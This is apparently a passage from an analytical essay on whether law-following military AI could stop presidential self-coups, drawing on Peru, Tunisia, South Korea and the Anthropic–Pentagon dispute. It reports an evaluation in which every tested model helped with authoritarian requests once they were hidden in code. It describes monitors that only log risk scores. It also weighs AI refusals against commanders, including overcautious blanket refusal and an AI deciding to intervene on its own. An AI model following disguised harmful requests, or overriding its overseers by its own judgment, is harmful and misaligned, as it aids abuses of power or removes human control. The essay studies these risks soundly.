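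OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The two reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff that day, Amodei called it "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was taking over his customer. In principle, a technical safeguard is a better check than a contract clause because it can stop a request as it arrives. But it would restrain a president only if someone outside the president's control ran it and if it was designed to detect the relevant requests. A filter built to catch surveillance of Americans might not flag a plan to seal off a building.

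### Rules inside the model

Developers can also train limits into the model itself. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. The company notes that people seizing power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, and worries that AI could remove that check. It tells Claude to refuse to help with such power grabs, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

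This resembles the argument from singular loyalty in the previous section, with Claude as one of those who can refuse. But Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so the document is weak evidence of what a military version of Claude would do.

Government customers also have reasons to want a model that refuses less. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners found a remedy. Anthropic can detect harmful use of the commercial version and sometimes intervene. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the monitor on Claude Gov only records a risk score for each request, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Prosecutors could use those records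 after a failed self-coup, but the monitor would not stop one in progress.

The Dictatorship Eval tested whether leading AI models resist authoritarian requests, which gives some idea of how well trained-in limits hold up. Some models refused when the tester asked directly, but every model complied when the tester hid the request in code. AI models graded the replies, though none graded its own. The grading is probably sound, since a grader only had to decide whether the model had agreed to help. But on harder tests, the same researcher has since seen large gaps between a standard AI grader and human experts.

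The result for hidden requests matters more for self-coups than the result for direct ones. Most of the people who carried out Yoon's plan in South Korea were ordered to do things like fly somewhere or close a gate, not to overthrow the constitution. An AI system asked to rewrite the software that controls entry badges at a parliament would be in a similar position. Colonel Kim Moon-sang held up the helicopters because he asked what they were for. A model that never checked the purpose of a request would lack that protection, even if it firmly refused direct requests to help with a coup. But such checks would get in the way of ordinary work. The tester is uneasy about a coding tool that scans every request for its morality, and many programmers would presumably switch to another tool.

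A president would also be a more capable adversary than the tester, because governments can hire people skilled at getting models to break their rules and can try as often as they like.

Failing a chat test is stronger evidence about military systems than passing one. If a public model helps with an authoritarian request, there is little reason to expect a more permissive government version to refuse, but the government version may still comply when the public model refuses. Military software may also give a model coordinates and schedules with none of the political context that a chat question contains. A more useful test would replay a real attempt, such as the night of 3 December 2024, on the system the army uses. Testers would issue the orders in fragments, add a decree and a disputed court ruling, and count how often the system helped. They would also need to include lawful emergencies,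 because a system could score perfectly on self-coups by refusing everything. O'Keefe and his co-authors would require proof before deployment, and that proof would need a test of this kind.

### Orders that are hard to judge

If a military AI system had passed such tests and really did follow the law, how much it helped against past self-coup attempts would have depended on the rule it used when the law was in dispute. The table compares three possible rules, assuming that the system can identify an order's purpose.

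| Order | The system judges legality itself | It obeys until a court forbids the order | It refuses until a court approves the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992: close Congress | Refuses; the constitution gave no such power | Obeys; no ruling came before the army acted | Refuses |
| Guatemala, 1993: enforce the dissolution | Refuses | Stops on the first day, if it still recognises the dismissed judges | Refuses |
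| Tunisia, 2021: keep legislators out | Uncertain | Obeys; no constitutional court existed | Refuses indefinitely |
| Peru, 2022: enforce the dissolution | Refuses; Castillo had not met the conditions | Obeys; no ruling came before the attempt failed | Refuses |
| South Korea, 2024: remove legislators | Probably refuses | Obeys; no court ruled that night | Refuses |

Law-following AI would have made the biggest difference in Peru in 1992, because a force that checked its orders against the constitution would have refused to support Fujimori. Even people without legal expertise could see that he was breaking the law. The officers who helped him wanted freedom to fight the war as they chose and protection from prosecution, motives a machine would not have had.

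Tunisia is a much harder case because Saied's order had partial legal cover, and a system allowed to take some legal risk might have obeyed it. Let *p* be the chance that an order is unlawful, and suppose that wrongly obeying does *c* times as much harm as wrongly refusing. Refusing is then better whenever *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the system should refuse only when it thinks the order is more likely unlawful than not. If wrongly closing a parliament is nine times as bad as wrongly leaving it open, the system should refuse whenever the chance that the order is unlawful is above 10 percent.

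Saied's order clearly fails the second standard, because Article 80 required parliament to be in permanent session and a frozen parliament cannot be. It might have passed the first, especially if the developers had trained the system to give weight to the president's reading of the constitution. The value of *c* is therefore a political choice that someone has to make before the crisis. A single tolerance for legal risk across all government work would be a mistake, because locking a parliament calls for more caution than delaying a tax refund.

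If the system deferred to the courts, it would not have to make this judgement itself. That would have worked well in Guatemala if its designers had told it to keep recognising whoever held office before a disputed decree. In Tunisia, the same rule would have given Saied everything he wanted, because the country had no constitutional court, a situation he had helped to bring about.

A system that waits for a court's approval would do best against all five orders, but it would also refuse when a legislature needs help. When rioters were inside the Capitol on 6 January 2021, a force that needed a judge's permission to enter would have arrived even later than the National Guard did. South Korea's 2025 amendment offers a possible solution by allowing soldiers to enter the Assembly if the Speaker permits it. A machine could check for that permission more reliably than a frightened captain, but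 it would also have to make sure that the Speaker had given it freely. In Tunisia, the plan leaked two months before the takeover involved holding the speaker of parliament in the palace.

Saied's decree of September 2021 raises a different problem because it required no new order to the soldiers already at parliament's gates. Software could do better than people in such a case if its designers made it recheck standing orders whenever the law or the facts changed. Keeping parliament closed beyond the original thirty days would then have required a new justification.

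None of these rules would stop a leader who changes the law first. Bolivia's court scrapped term limits without help from soldiers, and a system that deferred to judges would have accepted the ruling. If armies bought AI that reliably refused illegal orders, more leaders might turn to executive aggrandizement. That would still be some improvement, because aggrandizement is slower and gives opponents time to organise and vote.

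Anthropic's constitution uses a broader test than legality, based on whether someone gains power by a fair process, remains accountable to courts, elections or a free press, and acts openly. Saied's decree immediately looks bad by that test, and perhaps the Bolivian ruling does too. But reasonable people disagree about such questions far more often than about whether Congress has rejected two cabinets. A soldier who refused orders on those grounds would be making the kind of political judgement that Feaver fears from officers. The narrower legal test is safer for an armed machine, even though it will miss some power grabs.

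### Whoever trains the system can change the rule

A rule against unlawful orders is only useful if the president cannot have it removed. The D.C. Circuit's majority worried that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour in the next version. A government could likewise use its own engineers, or a more accommodating supplier, to remove the rule. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House asks for military AI that is "steerable", which fits badly with a rule that no commander can switch off.

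Part of the reply is that changing a model's limits takes time. According to the California ruling, a deployed Claude model stays as it is, and changing it means training a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model before anyone uses it. The Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic is a rough guide to how long this takes when a government is in a hurry. It needed about six months to move 90 percent of its classified work. Castillo, who acted hours before a vote on his removal, would not have had time. Bolsonaro had about three weeks left in office after he discussed his draft decree with the commanders. Fujimori, who took almost two years to choose his officers, would have had plenty of time to change the model too. Six months may also be too long an estimate, because adjusting a model that the military already holds could be much quicker than replacing it.

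Retraining a model to obey unlawful orders also leaves evidence. If the law required independent testers to examine every new version and report to the legislature, legislators would learn well before any troops moved that the model no longer refused such orders. Fujimori's Congress had no comparable warning, since nobody could test what a newly promoted general would do. But a president who controls the testers, or whom the legislature is afraid to confront, can ignore the report. Much as refusal now depends on officers, the rule would then depend on whether engineers, testers and legislators were willing to object, though they would be deciding months earlier and without soldiers threatening them.

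### A machine with a veto

Hegseth's complaint about "veto power" describes law-following AI fairly well, though it exaggerated what the two contract terms did. An army of such AI that could refuse its commander would be a veto player in Grewal's sense, and the unelected people who trained it would share that power. Guatemala in 1993 showed why an army with that power can be dangerous.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that aligning AI with the law is more legitimate than aligning it with anyone's values, because in a democracy elected representatives make the law. This is a good argument in clear cases. An AI system that refuses to close Congress would be enforcing Congress's own rules, and it would preserve an existing check, since officers already have a similar duty. The argument is weaker in doubtful cases, because the law does not set the value of *c*, and whoever sets it has real influence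 on the outcome.

The danger also grows with the number of units that run the same model. If the model wrongly refuses an order, it could halt an entire force, perhaps during an invasion, whereas a colonel who makes the same mistake delays only one unit. An enemy might try to provoke such a refusal with a forged court ruling. This risk is serious, and it supports the Pentagon's complaint about software that blocks a use without warning.

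Designers could reduce the danger by keeping the refusals narrow. The system could follow the ordinary chain of command abroad and apply the strict rule only to orders to use force against the country's own legislature, courts and election officials. Few real wars require a government to detain its legislators, so the military would lose little. The system should also do nothing beyond refusing, which means it should not arrest the president, choose a successor or send itself to guard the Assembly. Standing by can also help the president, but a force that could decide by itself to intervene would be capable of a military coup.

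The president could also respond to a refusal by giving the order to human soldiers, who would have to decide whether to carry out something the army's own system had rejected as illegal. If every commander could see that rejection, it might work like the 2022 statement by Peru's joint command. But if the system was wrong about the law, the rejection could mislead all of them at once, so commanders would also need to see the reasons for it.
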